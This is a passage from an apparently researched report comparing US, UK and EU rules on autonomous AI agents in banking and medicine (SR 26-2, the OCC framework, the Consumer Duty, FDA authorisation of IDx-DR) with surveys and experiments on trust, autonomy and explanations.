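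SR 26-2 isn't binding, even for the models it covers. It states that it sets no enforceable standards and that failing to comply with it will not lead to supervisory criticism. But according to a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for skipping outcomes analysis, but if the scorer then makes thousands of bad loans, the missing analysis could become part of the case that the bank was run unsafely.

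The agencies also withdrew older documents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded its handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Lending law didn't change, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, whether a person, a regression or an agent produced the refusal. In remarks summarised in July by the law firm Orrick (2026), Bowman said that using AI directly in decisions about individual customers' credit raises more substantial compliance problems than other uses do. She seems to have had obligations of this kind in mind.

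In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

Bank regulators were already scrutinizing AI in routine examinations by June (Quartz, 2026). In September, the umbrella group of the state agencies that supervise about 79% of American banks published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026). Six people familiar with the matter said that banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

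On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) after the federal government's new name for the technology. The framework is mainly meant for generative and agentic systems, so it partly fills the gap that SR 26-2 left. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). Classifying agents by the consequences of failure is sensible, and it avoids having to decide which technologies count as advanced.

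According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework distinguishes approval before an action takes effect from live monitoring by someone with the practical ability to intervene. The choice between them may depend on the possible consequences, whether the bank can reverse the action, and how many actions the agent takes. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For an agent that pays invoices, that would mean tracking the error rate and watching for a single payment of $1 million to the wrong account.

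Nearly every sentence in the framework uses "may" or "could", and Morrison Foerster point out that it creates no expectations or requirements for banks. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, because it gives a fairly good idea of what examiners are likely to ask about agents. Banks have no official account of which answers would be good enough.

### Named managers and good outcomes in Britain

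Suppose a British bank lets an AI agent move customers' savings to accounts with higher interest. The agent overlooks withdrawal penalties, and thousands of customers lose money. Existing financial rules hold the bank responsible, and possibly one of its executives, although Britain has no general AI statute that assigns responsibility for such losses.

Under the statute behind the Senior Managers Regime, a senior manager is guilty of misconduct if the firm broke a rule in an area the manager was responsible for and the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove that failure. A manager is therefore not automatically liable for every error an AI agent makes, but can't avoid liability just by saying that the agent acted alone.

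Reasonable steps are much harder to define when a system acts thousands of times a day. The executive in charge of savings can't check every transfer. Reasonable steps would presumably include testing the agent on accounts with penalties, limiting how much money it can move, watching complaints, and having a way to stop it. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how this duty and others apply as AI becomes more autonomous. Until it does, an executive can't be sure how much testing is enough, and the executive's safest course may be to have a person approve more actions than the customers' interests require.

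The Mills Review also argues that personal accountability could stop firms in a technological arms race from treating regulatory sanctions as just another cost (quoted in A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). This is a good answer to the earlier problem of firms that profit from unchecked agents because others bear part of the loss. But personal accountability can also make an executive reject an agent that would serve customers better than the existing staff do. The review doesn't measure which effect is larger.

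The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. Firms must also monitor the outcomes their customers get and act when these are poor. In the savings example, the bank would risk breaching the duty even if the agent had followed its instructions perfectly, because the bank should foresee that withdrawal penalties could wipe out the extra interest.

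The Consumer Duty is a binding form of continuous evaluation, though it covers results for customers rather than the accuracy of a model. This helps with agents because a bank can count the customers who lost money without knowing how the agent reasoned. The Duty doesn't specify when a person must approve an action. Firms told the Mills Review that they were unsure how to demonstrate good outcomes when an agent keeps changing what it does for each customer, and how a customer's consent stays meaningful when the agent acts continuously.

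Other cases involve agents that work for the customer. Existing payment rules assume that a human approves the payment. If a customer's agent sends a bank a mistaken payment request, the customer, the bank and the agent's provider could each blame another. A&O Shearman report the review's view that a firm unsure who would bear such a loss will probably demand its own human confirmation at each step. The review calls for a standard way for customers to give agents limited authority, and to withdraw it, so that firms could verify this authority without asking the customer each time.

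The review, published on 6 July 2026, is not binding. Its seven recommendations are for the FCA, which planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later that year. Mills doubted that full autonomy would fit the current framework or be acceptable to British society, but he found the framework sound, and the firms that responded wanted only clarity about it.

### How the FDA authorises a system that decides alone

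The FDA had to address autonomous AI earlier than the financial regulators. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. A nurse or assistant in a primary care clinic takes the photographs, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

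IDx, the company that made the software, had to show that the whole process worked in the clinics where people would use it. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) ran the trial at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of retinal photography operated the camera after brief training. They compared the software's decisions with those of an expert reading centre that used better images. Before the trial, they had set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Among the 819 patients the researchers could fully analyse, sensitivity was about 87% and specificity about 90%.

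At these rates, the software would tell about one in eight patients with the disease to come back in a year. The FDA accepted this because the disease usually progresses slowly and many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined. A bank that refuses to use an agent that makes any errors is applying a stricter standard than the FDA applied to this medical device.

The FDA authorized IDx-DR through De Novo, a procedure for new kinds of device whose risks the agency thinks it can control without its most demanding form of approval. The decision created a category for retinal diagnostic software and set conditions that every later product in it must meet, including clinical performance data, training for users, and a protocol that describes which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Rivals could then apply by showing that their products were substantially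 equivalent to a device already on the market, and the FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022.

IDx-DR didn't learn from new patients while it was in use. If it had, the FDA would have had trouble saying which version it had authorised. A manufacturer normally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule is reasonable for a hip implant, but it discourages frequent improvements to software.

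Congress addressed this in December 2022 by giving the FDA clear authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance, finalised in 2024, recommends that the plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, set out how it will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might allow the maker of a retinal scanner to retrain it for a second camera if sensitivity on a fixed set of test images stays above 85%. The company could then release the new version without another submission. The plan wouldn't cover a version that failed the test or the use of the scanner for a different disease.

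A change control plan is probably the closest any of these regimes comes to setting rules in advance for a system that changes. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn in use, under which changes the provider specified at the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. But the American plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes deliberately, not drift that begins at the hospital, for instance when it buys a different camera.

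The ordinary reporting rules may not catch a gradual decline in a device's performance. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices. But a scanner that misses slightly more disease each year might never be linked to an incident, because patients and doctors would learn of the missed disease much later, if at all. The FDA can impose further monitoring on particular devices, but it has no general rule requiring hospitals to keep retesting AI. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests that it didn't consider the problem solved.

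### When a doctor's review replaces the regulator's

The FDA never reviews many of the AI tools used in hospitals. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must use medical information to support recommendations to a healthcare professional. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

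A program that reads a patient's record and suggests an antibiotic may fall outside FDA regulation if it shows the doctor the relevant test results and the guideline behind the suggestion. If it sends the prescription to the pharmacy by itself, it can't use this exemption, because no professional reviews the basis for the prescription. A program that advises patients directly can't use the exemption either.

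Transparency and human oversight therefore replace evaluation by the regulator. This is safe only if doctors actually review the basis for the recommendations, and the automation problems Bainbridge described give some reason to doubt that they will. Developers also have an incentive to keep a doctor nominally in charge, since this avoids the cost of a trial like the one for IDx-DR. The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, whereas the EU Court in *SCHUFA* asked how much lenders actually relied on the score. A hospital whose doctors approve every suggestion might therefore meet the American test but fail the European one.

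In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to loosen its policy on software that makes recommendations to doctors. Under the 2022 version, software that offered only a single recommendation generally counted as a device. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't change the statute, but more tools will reach doctors without the FDA having checked their accuracy, which makes doctors' own checks more important.

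States largely decide who may practise medicine. Even with FDA authorisation, a company that wants its system to prescribe may need a change in state law or a waiver like the one Utah has granted.

### Whether missing guidance holds adoption back

Banks have complained for years that supervision slows AI. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, told the White House that outdated supervisory frameworks delay tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) is more critical of the industry but agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment.

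These complaints are about guidance that fits badly. The exclusion of April 2026 solved that problem for generative and agentic AI but left them without guidance. If SR 11-7 was a major obstacle, large American banks should have adopted agents faster after April than British banks did, since the British principles on model risk still cover AI. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and it would be hard to interpret because the models improved a lot in the same months.

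A better argument that missing guidance slows adoption concerns liability. The invoice agent, with its known error rate of 0.5%, gains the organisation $10 per case when each error costs $2,000. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a regulator will later treat such errors as unsafe practice, raising the cost of each to $30,000. The expected cost of an error is then $4,800, and the agent loses $4 per case, so the organisation refuses to use it. If the regulator settled the question in advance, there would be a 90% chance of a favourable answer, and the organisation would then use the agent. Clear guidance would therefore be worth an average of $9 per case, even though it would not make the agent more accurate.

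The same calculation shows why regulatory clarity doesn't always increase adoption. If the regulator announced that every error would cost $30,000, no sensible organisation would use the agent. Firms that ask for clarity presumably expect, or at least hope for, a favourable answer.

However, most firms in the British survey cited at the start had deployed agents without waiting for rules written specifically for them. The American Banker article argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but that not replacing it is dangerous. SR 11-7 dealt with one model at a time, with a named owner and an independent validator. When one agent's output becomes another's input, an error can spread through a whole process without anyone being responsible for it.

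The article also cites a Government Accountability Office finding that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, but it goes too far in suggesting that the guidance therefore carried full supervisory force whatever its label. The finding didn't make the guidance enforceable. It concerned a statute that requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress and defines "rule" broadly enough to include many statements of policy. The article also predicts that examiners will ask banks how they test their agents anyway, which the OCC's November framework has since confirmed.

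Lending law and the ban on unsafe practices still cover a bank's agents, so "ungoverned" is also too strong a word for the current position. A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), argues that the agencies left these systems out because the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because governance doesn't apply to them. But the existing rules mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, and they don't specify how a bank should test an agent before launch.

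Missing guidance probably has different effects at different levels of autonomy. Where a person still approves the agent's actions, banks proceed with their own controls, some of which will be poor. Where the agent would act alone, uncertainty about who pays for its mistakes gives banks a reason to keep a person in place. That would fit the British pattern of many agents and very little broad autonomy, although the pattern would also fit if agents aren't reliable enough yet. IDx-DR shows that a regulator can allow an autonomous system onto the market when it specifies the evidence it requires. The case also counts against the strong form of the claim that trust matters more than capability, since most of that evidence concerned the system's accuracy.

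The table sets each rule against the conditions that are supposed to make autonomous AI acceptable.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Transparency | Human oversight | Continuous evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Instructions for the bank; notice and explanation for the applicant | Competent people can overrule or stop the system; no approval of each decision | Provider monitors performance throughout the system's life |
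| GDPR, as read by the EU Court | Yes, now | Explanation of the procedure actually applied | Human intervention on request, where the decision rests on contract or consent | No specific duty to retest |
| SR 26-2 | No; excludes generative and agentic AI | Internal documentation | Experts challenge the model as a whole | Outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring |
| OCC examiner framework | No | Records and internal reporting | Prior approval or live monitoring, depending on consequences | Thresholds and escalation, suited to the use |
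| UK Senior Managers Regime | Yes, on individuals | No specific duty to explain outputs | A named manager takes reasonable steps | Probably part of reasonable steps |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yes, on firms | Communications that customers can understand | No fixed form | Firm monitors customers' outcomes and acts on poor ones |
| FDA device authorisation | Yes | Labelling, including test performance | Not for each decision, if the evidence supports autonomous use | Incident reports; tests before planned updates |
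| FDA decision-support exemption | Statute binds; guidance does not | Professional can review the basis for each recommendation | Professional decides | No FDA requirement |

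## Surveys of firms, professionals and the public

The survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026 is the best recent evidence on how much regulated firms let AI do. The regulators asked firms about specific levels of autonomy, and unlike most organisations that survey AI adoption, they don't sell AI or advice about it.

### What British financial firms let agents do

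According to DIGIT, 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which covered agents in detail. Of the 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The most common use, also at 80%, was supporting human decisions. Some 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which could start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement.

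These shares add up to more than 100%, so firms could evidently report several kinds of agent. The 2% represents about two of the 105 firms. Those firms were not a random sample, and the regulators describe the results as evidence about the firms that took part. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%. Firms with agents may also have been more willing to complete a questionnaire about them. If none of the other 91 firms had any, the share with agents among all 196 would be 43% instead of 80%.

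The 46% figure probably matters more than the 2%. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale of autonomy for medical AI, in which delegation begins when a system may act without a person authorising that particular case at the time. An agent that acts within predefined rules probably meets this test, however narrow the rules. Nearly half the British firms may therefore have delegated some actions already, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to let AI act.

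Only 16% of firms used agents to communicate with customers automatically, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself.

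The earlier invoice calculation predicts this caution. A clumsy email to a customer costs a bank much less than a payment to the wrong account, so a bank could let an agent send emails but not make payments, even if it thought the agent was equally accurate at both. The pattern doesn't show whether banks doubt the agents, the evidence about them, or their own ability to recover the money.

### Controls that firms say they have

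Of the firms that completed the questionnaire, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and about half reported periodic reviews. Since 80% had deployed agents, at least about 30% must have had agents without reporting ongoing monitoring. British firms therefore don't generally require continuous evaluation before using agents, but they may still require it before letting agents act alone.

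The regulators could check this with the answers they already have. About 48 firms had agents acting within predefined rules and about 57 did not. If monitoring were much more common in the first group, that would support the adoption claim, but only weakly, because large firms may be more likely to have both such agents and monitoring, and because a firm might start monitoring only after it had let its agents act.

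In the survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external AI systems as a major constraint on adopting them, behind information security and operational resilience at 40%. Yet external suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety.

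Some of the increase may come from a change in which firms answered. Even so, opacity has not kept external AI out of important work. If a firm complains about opacity but still buys the system, its concern wasn't serious enough to prevent the purchase. Opacity may still have slowed adoption, or led firms to keep a person in charge of systems they couldn't inspect.

### Where the figure of 93% comes from

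In the Cloud Security Alliance's *2026 Industry Survey Report* (2026), 93% of respondents at financial firms that used agents said the agents had some autonomy, while 7% said humans made all the decisions. Of all these respondents, 55% reported limited autonomy, where AI performs tasks under active human oversight. Another 33% reported conditional autonomy, where AI acts independently in low-risk situations within guardrails, and 5% reported high autonomy, where it acts independently even on critical matters.

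The 93% is the sum of the last three groups, so more than half of it is agents that people actively supervise. "Conditional autonomy" meant in the British survey that a person had to approve certain actions, but in the Alliance's survey that the agent could take low-risk actions alone.

The two surveys also use different denominators, since the British percentages cover all 105 firms and the Alliance's cover only organisations with agents. The table converts the Alliance's percentages to shares of all respondents' organisations, using its finding that 62% of them used agents.

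| | British survey | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 105 regulated firms | 340 individuals worldwide |
| Organisations with agents | 80% | 62% |
| Agents support or work under people | 80% | About 38% |
| Agents act alone within limits | 46% | About 20% |
| Agents act alone more broadly | 2% | About 3% |
| Several answers possible? | Apparently yes | Apparently no |

The headline figures are 93% and 2%, but at the highest level of autonomy the gap is only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. One level down, the British firms report more autonomy than the Alliance's respondents, partly because the firms could give several answers. Almost all of the gap between the headline figures therefore comes from how autonomy is defined.

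The choice of respondents matters more for other figures. The Alliance recruited people through its membership, its financial services working group, partner organisations and industry events. They worked in fields such as cloud computing, security and compliance, some of them for cloud providers or regulators. Since the Alliance surveyed individuals, several could have described the same bank, and a junior security analyst may not know what the payments department allows.

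It also defined agents broadly enough to include simple task bots. The most common use was customer service, including chatbots, reported by 63% of the organisations with agents. That is about 39% of all respondents, compared with the 16% of British firms that used agents for automated customer communications.

Estimates of AI adoption in British finance can vary widely depending on which firms are surveyed. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. A few months earlier, the Bank of England had reported 75% for financial firms. Part of the difference comes from including real estate, but the government survey also covered many more small firms, and across the economy large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI. Both figures could be right, but either would be misleading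 as the adoption rate for finance as a whole.

### Surveys by companies with something to sell

Anjuna, which sponsored the Alliance's report, sells a platform for controlling AI agents that uses confidential computing. The report finds too little control over agents and suggests confidential computing as a possible remedy. The percentages could still be accurate, and the Alliance published the unflattering breakdown of its headline figure and warned readers to treat the results as directional. But a sponsor can influence which questions a survey includes and which answers appear in the press release, where a figure of 93% draws more attention than one of 5%.

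The same organisation, in a survey with Strata Identity, which sells identity software, described companies as being in a "time-to-trust" phase (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The phrase implies that companies are waiting until they trust the agents, but they might equally be waiting for the agents to improve or for the price to fall.

The wording of a survey question can make the results misleading even without a sponsor. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI was able to act independently. An executive could truthfully say this about software with an autonomous mode that the company has never switched on.

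*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat that comes closer to measuring reliance. VentureBeat asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let some changes to live software go ahead on automated test results, without human review, or were preparing to allow this within a year. The share that did or were preparing to fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, while companies kept investing in tools to evaluate their agents.

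If the fall were real, it would count against the view that more evaluation brings more autonomy. Companies may have tested their agents properly for the first time and disliked the results. A drop of 19 points in one month could also mean that different companies answered the survey. The figure combines companies that had already removed review with companies that only planned to, and plans are much easier to abandon.

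The large consultancies have published bigger surveys with similar limits. Gartner, which sells research and advice to technology buyers, surveyed 360 managers of business software in 2025 and found that 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. Because that figure includes managers who were only considering agents, the share that had deployed one must have been smaller. McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), with nearly 2,000 respondents, is more useful because it includes a question about harm. About half of those whose organisations used AI had seen at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third reported consequences from inaccurate output, which is a good reason to distrust the systems that produced it.

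### When "lack of trust" is a correct judgement

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 45% of respondents named lack of trust in AI outputs as a barrier to adoption, and the same share named lack of AI expertise. Data privacy and security was the most common barrier, at 54%. Fewer respondents named unclear regulation (36%), unclear return on investment (29%) or organisational resistance (5%).

Supporters of the trust explanation could cite the 45%, but that figure doesn't show why a bank distrusts an agent. One bank may have found in testing that the agent misreads 3% of loan files. Another may distrust an agent even though it made fewer errors in tests than the bank's own staff. Both would give the same survey answer, but a better model would change the first bank's mind and might not change the second's.

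The low figure for organisational resistance is a little more informative. If employees' unease were keeping sound systems out of use, more than one respondent in 20 would presumably have cited resistance. However, many respondents were managers or directors in security and technology, who may not notice resistance among loan officers or may not think of their own caution as resistance.

A more basic problem with asking people about barriers is that the concerns they state may not be what prevents adoption. Respondents probably over-report respectable reasons for caution, such as privacy, and under-report embarrassing ones, such as fear of blame. They may also name a real concern that doesn't affect the decision. If a bank's lawyers have already ruled out autonomous lending, its managers may still worry about accuracy, but solving that problem wouldn't change what the bank does.

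### What people in healthcare mean by trust

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 Americans who build, install or use healthcare AI. The interviews took place between August and December 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. They found near-total human oversight. One interviewee called current systems "0% autonomous", and another knew of none that would make a clinical judgement by itself.

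The researchers' conclusion that fully autonomous AI doesn't exist in clinical settings is too strong, because in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to make screening decisions without a clinician's interpretation. The interviewees were probably thinking of agents built on language models, but they didn't agree on what an agent was. Developers tended to define agents by planning and tool use, while people closer to patients meant automated workflows with fixed steps. If a survey asked both groups how autonomous their agents were, they would be answering about different things.

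Aránguiz Dias and colleagues call trust the primary barrier to adoption, but their interviewees' concerns, and the solutions to them, are more varied than that label suggests.

| Concern | What would resolve it |
|---|---|
| A multi-agent system, asked twice which trials a patient could join, found four and then none | A more consistent system |
| Surgeons remain "on the hook" for the outcome | A change in who is liable |
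| Clinicians want to see the reasoning behind a high-stakes recommendation | A faithful explanation |
| Ordering a wheelchair involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms | Better integration with the hospital's work |
| Private companies may put profit first | Evidence about the provider's motives, or outside controls on it |

The first concern is about capability, and the fourth is about both capability and how hospitals organise their work. Only the last would clearly remain if an agent worked reliably, explained itself honestly and came with its own liability cover. If "trust" covers every concern in the table, saying that trust decides adoption is true but uninformative.

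The sample was small, and most of the interviewees were researchers, developers or executives. Only a medical student and a nurse practitioner were listed as clinical end users, and none took part as a patient. Some joined because earlier interviewees referred them. The researchers asked everyone about trust, so its prominence in the answers is not surprising. The interviews took place about a year ago, so some complaints about inconsistent systems may be out of date.

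Interviews can show how clinicians set different standards for different tasks. One interviewee said a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit can correct mistakes, but not in an emergency room. Start-ups concentrate on billing and insurance approvals, where errors rarely endanger patients. A tool that helps program brain implants cuts the clinician's time from 15 minutes per patient to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. The hospital saves most of the clinician's time without having to trust the tool alone, so it has little reason to remove the review.

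### Doctors, lawyers, patients and the public

Larger surveys of professionals suggest that concern and use can grow together. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,183 physicians in November 2024 and found that two-thirds had used AI in their practice, up from 38% a year earlier. Nearly half (47%) ranked increased oversight as the regulatory action that would most increase their trust in AI tools. They meant oversight by regulators or other authorities, not a doctor's review of each output. Most (88%) also thought a designated feedback channel was important. Such a channel would help with continuous evaluation because doctors see errors that the developer doesn't.

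Lawyers also reported both AI use and concern about it. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of respondents worked at firms that used AI, up from 11% the year before, and about three-quarters were concerned about accuracy. Lawyers' use of unreliable tools shows that this concern was justified but didn't always lead them to check the output.

Both surveys are about two years old and mostly concern tools that assist a professional, so they can't show what a doctor or lawyer would require before letting a system act alone. Physicians who chose oversight from a list of regulatory actions preferred it to the other options, but they didn't say whether they would use more AI if they got it.

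Patients have less contact with the technology and less information about it. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their own healthcare provider relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosing disease and recommending treatments. Pew didn't tell respondents how accurate the AI was or whether a doctor would check it, so they had to make their own assumptions. They probably had different systems in mind, ranging from an unchecked chatbot to a scanner that outperforms radiologists.

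Patients' trust in medical AI may depend more on the hospital than on the software. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,039 American adults. About 66% had low trust in their healthcare system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool didn't harm them. People who trusted the healthcare system in general were much more likely to trust it with AI, but knowing more about AI made no clear difference. If general trust leads to trust in the use of AI, publishing a model's test results would do little to reassure patients who already distrust their hospital.

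The broadest survey is by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI governance. The 2025 edition covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least a fifth of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, which rules out trust as a general condition for adoption. This is not necessarily irrational, because most everyday uses are easy to check or do little harm when they fail.

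In the 2023 edition, which covered 17 countries, three-quarters of people said they would be more willing to trust AI given assurances such as monitoring for accuracy, human oversight and independent checks. These assurances are close to the three conditions in the adoption claim. But almost nobody has a reason to say that extra safeguards would make them trust a system less, and the question didn't include any drawbacks. A patient who wants a doctor to check every prescription may feel differently if checking delays it by three days.

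### A survey that could separate trust from capability

A survey can provide some of the evidence needed to test the adoption claim if researchers randomly vary the system each person considers, instead of asking respondents what worries them.

Suppose researchers recruit bank managers who can approve new systems, and describe to them an agent that refunds disputed card payments. Each description gives an error rate, either 0.5% or 2%, from an independent test on the bank's own cases. The researchers also vary at random whether the bank can reconstruct each decision, whether it monitors errors and suspends the agent above a set limit, and whether the bank or the provider pays for mistakes. The managers then choose the most autonomy they would allow, from drafting refunds for approval to paying them without review of individual cases.

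If 20% of managers let an unmonitored agent pay refunds alone and 35% let a monitored agent with the same stated error rate do so, monitoring increases their willingness to delegate. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 140 managers in each group if each manager saw one description, which is more than the whole British sample. Showing each manager several descriptions would reduce the number of managers needed.

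Even this result would not reflect trust alone, because monitoring also makes an agent safer by stopping a run of errors early. A manager might allow a monitored agent for the same reason they would allow a more accurate one. The researchers could control for this by also giving every description the same expected annual loss, after accounting for the losses that monitoring would prevent. If monitoring still made a difference, the managers would be responding to something beyond the average cost of errors, such as the risk of an unusually bad year or the need to defend the decision afterwards. Varying who pays for the losses would help to separate fear of liability from these other concerns.

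Managers might also disbelieve the stated error rate, particularly if it looks like a vendor's figure, so the researchers should ask what rate managers would expect in their own bank. A manager who reads 0.5% but expects 3% doubts the evidence, and better testing might remove that doubt. A manager who accepts 0.5%, believes that staff do worse, and still refuses is much closer to what the strong form of the claim describes.

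Survey respondents who say they would let a hypothetical agent issue refunds face no consequences if it pays the wrong person. The British regulators, who surveyed firms in 2022, 2024 and 2026, could study real decisions by following the same firms from one round to the next. They would need to record what each agent may do without approval, when the firm introduced each control, and when it changed the underlying model. If firms mostly extended autonomy soon after a model upgrade, capability would look like the main constraint. If they extended it after adding monitoring to an unchanged model, that would be the first good evidence from real decisions that such controls are a condition for adoption, although firms may add monitoring because they have already decided to grant more autonomy.

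## Experiments on explanations and disclosure

Dozens of experiments have randomly varied what people learn about an AI system, or about whether someone used one. Those below show whether transparency raises trust and whether it improves decisions, though none measured how much autonomy managers would grant. A hospital needs to know both, because if explanations make doctors trust a system more but don't help them catch its errors, the system becomes easier to adopt but no safer.

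### Visible formulas and heatmaps

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. The simplest formula used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms.

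In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw a more complex model as a black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Yet they followed the predictions no more closely, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying them. The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

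One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the two groups essentially disappeared.

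In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from a deliberately biased one. Half also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

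According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia, but some clinicians still accepted the diagnosis. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

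| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps' apparent benefit against the biased models, about 2 points, was not statistically significant. The true benefit could plausibly have been as large as 7 points, so the experiment doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless. But even a 7-point benefit would have left clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI.

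Later research on medical images is consistent with this. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced each prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. The review also found that only eight studies, fewer than one in six, had a low risk of bias.

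### Explanations written by a language model

Language models can produce written explanations, which ought to be easier to assess than a coloured patch on an X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others received output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

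In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning accepted its wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, and those who saw only the diagnosis accepted them 25% to 31% of the time. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The reasoning made more difference when GPT-4 was right. Radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning, and 81% to 90% without it.

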